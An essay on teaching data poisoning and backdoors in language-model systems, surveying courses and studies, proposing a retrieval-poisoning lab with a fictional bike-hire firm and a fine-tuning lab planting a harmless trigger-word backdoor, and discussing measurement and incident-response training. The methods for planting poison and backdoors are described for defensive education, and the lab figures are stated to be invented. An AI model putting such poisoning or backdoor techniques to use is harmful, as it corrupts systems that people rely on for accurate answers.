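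Most of the other courses teach attack and prevention. In Antisyphon Training's *Attacking and Defending AI*, learners solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which they break into a practice system to find a hidden string. The system runs on OpenWebUI, a program for running language models, and some challenges involve attacks on retrieval. Hack The Box's *Master AI data attacks with a new course* announces a module, labelled "offensive", in which learners poison data to make a model less accurate. AppSecEngineer's *Attacking and Defending Data Poisoning (OWASP LLM08:2025)* is a one-hour course with two cloud labs. Its title is confusing because OWASP's 2025 list gives poisoning the number LLM04 and uses LLM08 for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

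CMD+CTRL Security's *Defending Python AI Applications from Data and Model Poisoning* (LAB 369) is meant to teach learners to detect tampering, enforce provenance, isolate untrusted sources, monitor for anomalies and apply secure training methods. The page lists the lab as 5 minutes long and worth 0.1 professional education credits. The two figures agree, so the duration may not be a misprint, but nobody could practise all of those skills in five minutes.

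Some universities publish their teaching materials. *Authentic Learning Approach for Data Poisoning Vulnerability in LLMs* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues) describes a lab that runs in a web browser. Students start with a simple example, follow a guided exercise and then try to improve on its detection methods. In *Week 4* of Li's course on attacks against machine learning, students build and detect backdoors in image classifiers rather than language models.

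George Washington University's *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (2026) gives learners a deliberately weak study assistant that retrieves from a small set of documents, some less trustworthy than others. Learners attack it, log each attempt and explain the root cause. The explanation is worth 25 of the 100 points, more than any single attack. The lab is part of a six-week programme for lecturers. The programme's schedule, in the university's *Faculty Development Summer Institute 2026* (2026), has sessions on prompt injection and data leakage but none named for poisoning.

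| Course | Length | Entry point for poison | Response practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 16 hours | AI pipeline in general | Investigation, triage and containment |
| Noble Desktop | 8 hours | None worked in detail | Yes, for prompt injection |
| Antisyphon Training | 8 hours | Document store | None in the syllabus |
| CMD+CTRL Security | 5 minutes | Training and fine-tuning data | Detection only |
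| Akter and colleagues | Self-paced | Models from outside suppliers | Detection and prevention |
| George Washington University | One afternoon | Document store | Root-cause analysis |
| Li | About 2.5 hours | Training data for image classifiers | Detection and mitigation |

None of these course descriptions lists an exercise that follows a poisoning incident from the first complaint to the last corrected answer. The courses on response use other attacks as their main example or don't name one, and the courses on poisoning stop before the cleanup. A team can build much of the missing exercise from two small labs.

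### A retrieval lab with a fictional company

The first lab needs a language model running on one computer, a vector index, and documents about a company that doesn't exist. The store stays offline and the assistant has no tools, so the false text can't reach a real index, a crawler or a customer. (The set-up and results of both labs are invented.)

Larkwheel hires out bicycles. The instructor writes 60 short passages about it, of which two give the deposit as £40 and two give the late fee as £5 an hour. Learners use a fixed set of 50 questions. Ten are differently worded questions about the deposit, ten are differently worded questions about the late fee, and 30 are about other subjects. Learners first ask all 50 with retrieval switched off. The model then has no information about Larkwheel, so this shows how often it guesses instead of answering that it doesn't know.

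The instructor then plants six passages, three giving the deposit as £90 and three giving the late fee as £15. At every stage, the learners ask the same 50 questions, using the same model and settings and five retrieved passages per question. They save each answer with its retrieved passages. They agree in advance to score an answer as false if it gives the planted figure as the right one, but not if it only mentions that the documents disagree.

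| Stage | False answers to the 20 target questions | Target questions that retrieved a planted passage | Correct answers to the 30 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| After poisoning | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| After deleting five of the planted files | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| After rebuilding the index | 3 | 8 | 29 |
| After deleting the sixth file and rebuilding again | 0 | 0 | 29 |

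Deleting the files made no difference until the index was rebuilt, because the index keeps its own copy of each passage. Learners who tested only after the rebuild would miss this, and might later delete a file at work and assume the problem was solved.

The learners found five files by searching for the false figures, but missed one that spelled out "ninety pounds". After the first rebuild, that passage still came up for eight of the ten deposit questions, although only three answers were false. A learner who retested with one random deposit question would have a 70% chance of getting the right answer and an 80% chance of seeing the planted passage in the log. The last column never changes, and Zou and colleagues also found no change for unrelated questions.

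Running the lab again with six extra passages that repeat true facts is a useful check. If the answers also change in that run, some of the effect comes from adding text rather than from the false figures. Learners can also raise the number of correct passages about the deposit from two to eight. They will probably see fewer false answers, as Zhang and colleagues did when they added correct passages to much larger stores.

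### A fine-tuning lab with a harmless trigger

In the second lab, learners plant a backdoor that makes a small open model answer in French when a question contains a made-up word. They start with 2,000 ordinary questions and English answers. In 100 of these, they add the word to the question and translate the answer into French. A program can easily check which language an answer is in, and an unexpected French answer harms nobody. The learners still keep the models offline and delete them afterwards so that nobody else downloads one.

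They also train a clean control model on the same 2,000 questions without the made-up word or any French. A strange word might make the model change language even without poisoning, and only the control shows whether it does. Because chance affects training, they train three poisoned models and three clean ones, using a different random seed for each pair. Then they give every model 100 prompts with the trigger, 100 without it and 100 with a misspelled version.

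| Model | Seed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Near-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1 | 88% | 99% | 81% |
| Poisoned | 2 | 61% | 100% | 93% |
| Poisoned | 3 | 94% | 99% | 72% |
| Clean control | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean control | 2 | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Clean control | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The controls almost never answer in French, so the poison causes the poisoned models' high rates. Clean accuracy doesn't distinguish the poisoned models from the controls. The third poisoned model has the strongest backdoor but also the least precise one, since it answers in French to 28% of the near-trigger prompts, which contain the misspelled word.

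The three poisoned models were trained on identical data, yet their success rates range from 61% to 94%. A learner who trained only one could report either figure as the effect of 100 poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues found an even wider range among their mid-sized agents, so the variation isn't limited to classroom models.

To show more convincingly that a backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary use, the learners can give all six models, unlabeled, to another group. That group has to pick out the three poisoned models using only ordinary prompts. Random guessing would identify all three one time in 20, and the prompts are unlikely to improve those odds much.

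### How far a test of 20 prompts can mislead

Classroom tests are often smaller than this. Suppose a backdoor works on 80% of triggered prompts, and a learner tries 20. The expected result is 16 successes, but the typical error in a measured rate is:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. A result of 13 to 19 successes (65% to 95%) would be unsurprising, and about 4% of tests would fall outside that range.

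In practice the learner knows the result and wants the true rate. The table gives 95% ranges for it, calculated with the Wilson method, which works for small samples and for results of zero:

| Prompts tested | True rate if 80% succeeded | True rate if none succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 0% to 16% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 0% to 4% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 0% to 1% |

If a learner tries a defence and successful attacks fall from 16 to 12 out of 20, the drop may be due to chance. With a true success rate of 70%, two such tests of the same unchanged model would differ by four or more about 22% of the time. A learner who tries several defences and reports the best is more likely to be misled.

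These calculations assume that each prompt provides independent evidence. Ten wordings of the deposit question don't, because they all depend on the same few passages. Extra prompts also can't make up for training with too few random seeds, because testing one model 400 times measures that model well but gives little evidence about what the next training run would produce.

### Which results apply to a real system

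Retrieval ranks passages the same way in a large store as in a small one. The six planted passages make up 9% of Larkwheel's store. That share seems unrealistically high, but the attack by Zou and colleagues worked with a far smaller one. In a real system, as in the lab, logs are useful and responders need to check whether the index has dropped a deleted document.

The exact success rate in a lab does not apply to other systems, because it depends on the model and the competing passages. The attack is also easier with a fictional company than with a famous one, which the model would already know something about.

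The fine-tuning lab shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have a backdoor, which large experiments have confirmed. The lab can't show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need elsewhere, because that number varies greatly with the training settings and the planted behaviour. If 50 examples fail to plant a backdoor in the lab, the same number could still work under other conditions.

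Detection rates are just as misleading. Suppose a filter catches 90 of the 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones:

| Dataset | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, 2,000 examples | 90 | 38 | 70% |
| Larger dataset, 100,000 examples | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The filter is equally good in both rows, but the poison is a much larger share of the lab's data.

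Learners can train the poisoned model further on clean examples and watch whether the French answers fade. This is a good exercise in before-and-after testing, but one short round is very different from the full post-training of a commercial assistant, which could make the answers fade more or less. A class also cannot recreate pretraining poisoning on the scale of the study by Souly and colleagues, which the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, calls the largest to date.

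### When the learner knows there is poison

Wrong answers in a poisoning lab nearly always come from poison, but at work they usually don't. Suppose a company gets 200 complaints a year about wrong answers and one of them comes from poisoning. A responder who always blamed poison would be right in nearly every lab exercise but wrong in 199 of the 200 real cases. Ordinary exercises therefore reward a habit that would waste a team's time and could lead it to accuse innocent colleagues.

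Knowing the trigger removes the hardest part of the work. A learner who has the made-up word can measure the backdoor in minutes, while a real responder may never find the word. Knowing how many passages the instructor planted also tells the learner when to stop looking. In the Larkwheel lab, someone who had found five files and knew there were six would keep going, but a real responder wouldn't know how many there were.

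An instructor can reduce this bias by mixing the cases. One false deposit might come from a planted passage, another from an old price list that somebody forgot to delete, and another from a model that misread a correct page. Some of the fine-tuned models should be clean. Learners shouldn't know how many cases of each kind there are. They should lose marks for calling an honest mistake an attack as well as for missing an attack.

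Students should also earn full marks for concluding that the evidence is inconclusive when it is, as is often the case for a model with an unknown trigger. George Washington University already awards 15 points in its lab for documentation, honest evidence and disclosing help from AI. An instructor could also withhold some of the logs, since companies often don't keep the complete records that labs usually do.

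Even so, people on a course about poisoning will expect to find it. The only real remedy is an unannounced drill, placed among the ordinary complaints a support team handles, with a manager ready to stop the drill if somebody is about to switch off a live service.

### Rehearsing the decisions

A lab leaves out most decisions that involve other people, such as whether to take an assistant offline and what to tell customers. Tabletop exercises are better for practising these decisions. Participants take roles in an imaginary organisation and receive a series of messages, called injects, that move the story forward.

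For a poisoned assistant, the opening inject might be a customer's complaint. An engineer then writes that the nightly index update starts in 20 minutes. The owner of a suspicious account says somebody else must have used it, and later the sales director asks to have the assistant back online by noon. None of this requires a model, so lawyers and support managers can take part.

Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, describe how software can make a tabletop exercise respond to what a team does. Their platform gives participants simulated email and other tools, and records when they reach each milestone. Exercise designers had the most trouble with the logic for what should happen if a team never takes the expected action. This logic matters a great deal in a poisoning exercise, because if nobody saves a copy of the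 index before the nightly update, the exercise should delete the evidence and make the team continue without it.

The US government has run exercises on AI incidents at a larger scale. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two, held with companies, federal agencies and international partners to improve how they share information. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the first exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies do the same.

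That is useful, but it is far from practising a cleanup. In *Thoughts*, Lucas praises the exercise and wants more like it, but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem and suggests starting from the particular information each party lacks. For poisoning, participants could work out what a customer who suspects a backdoor should send to the model's provider, and what the provider could reveal about its training data in return.

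### Does the training improve response?

No published study seems to test whether a poisoning lab or tabletop exercise makes people better at handling a later poisoning incident. The closest studies measure attitudes, knowledge or performance within the exercise.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested two capture-the-flag challenges on 15 students, nearly all of whom had done such challenges before. In one, students fed sentences to a simple text classifier until its confidence was high. In the other, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot, which retrained itself on customers' messages, so that it would misclassify one kind of cookie. The chatbot used an older type of classifier, not a large language model.

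Twelve students solved the first challenge and none solved the poisoning one. Afterwards, more of them agreed that machine learning and security are related, and they were more positive about using such challenges to teach machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues reasonably conclude that the approach engages students' interest, but the students didn't show that they could carry out the attack or respond to it. Just over half said 15 minutes was enough for the poisoning challenge, even though nobody had solved it, which suggests that learners' opinions are a poor measure of what they can do.

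Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAI*, report better knowledge and awareness after a series of workshops for people who work with AI. Poisoning came up in the lectures, though the labs concentrated on other attacks. The numbers are too small to support the claim:

| | 12-workshop version | 6-workshop version |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 26 | 30 |
| Completed | 5 | 11 |
| Answered the final survey | 2 | 5 |

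The two people who answered the first survey each got 24 of 30 knowledge questions right. They were among the few who had stayed for months of evening classes, so they were probably more motivated than the other 24 participants. According to the paper, the shorter version produced comparable learning, but seven people are too few to establish that.

Studies of tabletop exercises have involved many more people but have similar gaps in what they measure. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) screened 140 papers for *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* and reviewed 14 in detail. Only three dealt with assessing participants. Six discussed whether the exercise had worked, but none of these six reported a specific research method for finding out. The later paper by Vykopal and colleagues covers 25 exercises with 743 trainees and draws its lessons from questionnaires and discussions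 among eight instructors. It offers good advice on running an exercise but doesn't examine how the trainees handled real incidents afterwards.

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) analysed the emails and activity logs of 23 student teams. A statistical model using this data could predict fairly well which tasks the teams would complete, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such predictions could help an instructor notice a struggling team, but success in the exercise might not lead to success at work.

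Evidence from security training on topics other than poisoning is mixed. Nazari and colleagues cite an eight-month study that found no link between recently completing training and avoiding phishing emails. They also cite a meta-analysis that found positive but insufficient effects, and a simulation with 100 industrial employees in which adaptive training improved incident response time by 50%. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) cites earlier research showing that cybersecurity education has had little rigorous evaluation and that people can overestimate their own security awareness.

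A proper test would be simple but would need many participants. Researchers could randomly assign responders to a lab or to an equal amount of reading, then give everyone an unfamiliar simulated incident a few months later. They could measure how long each person took to contain it, how many planted passages and affected customers they found, and how often they blamed poisoning for an honest mistake. If half the reading group handled the incident correctly and the lab raised that to 70%, the study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.
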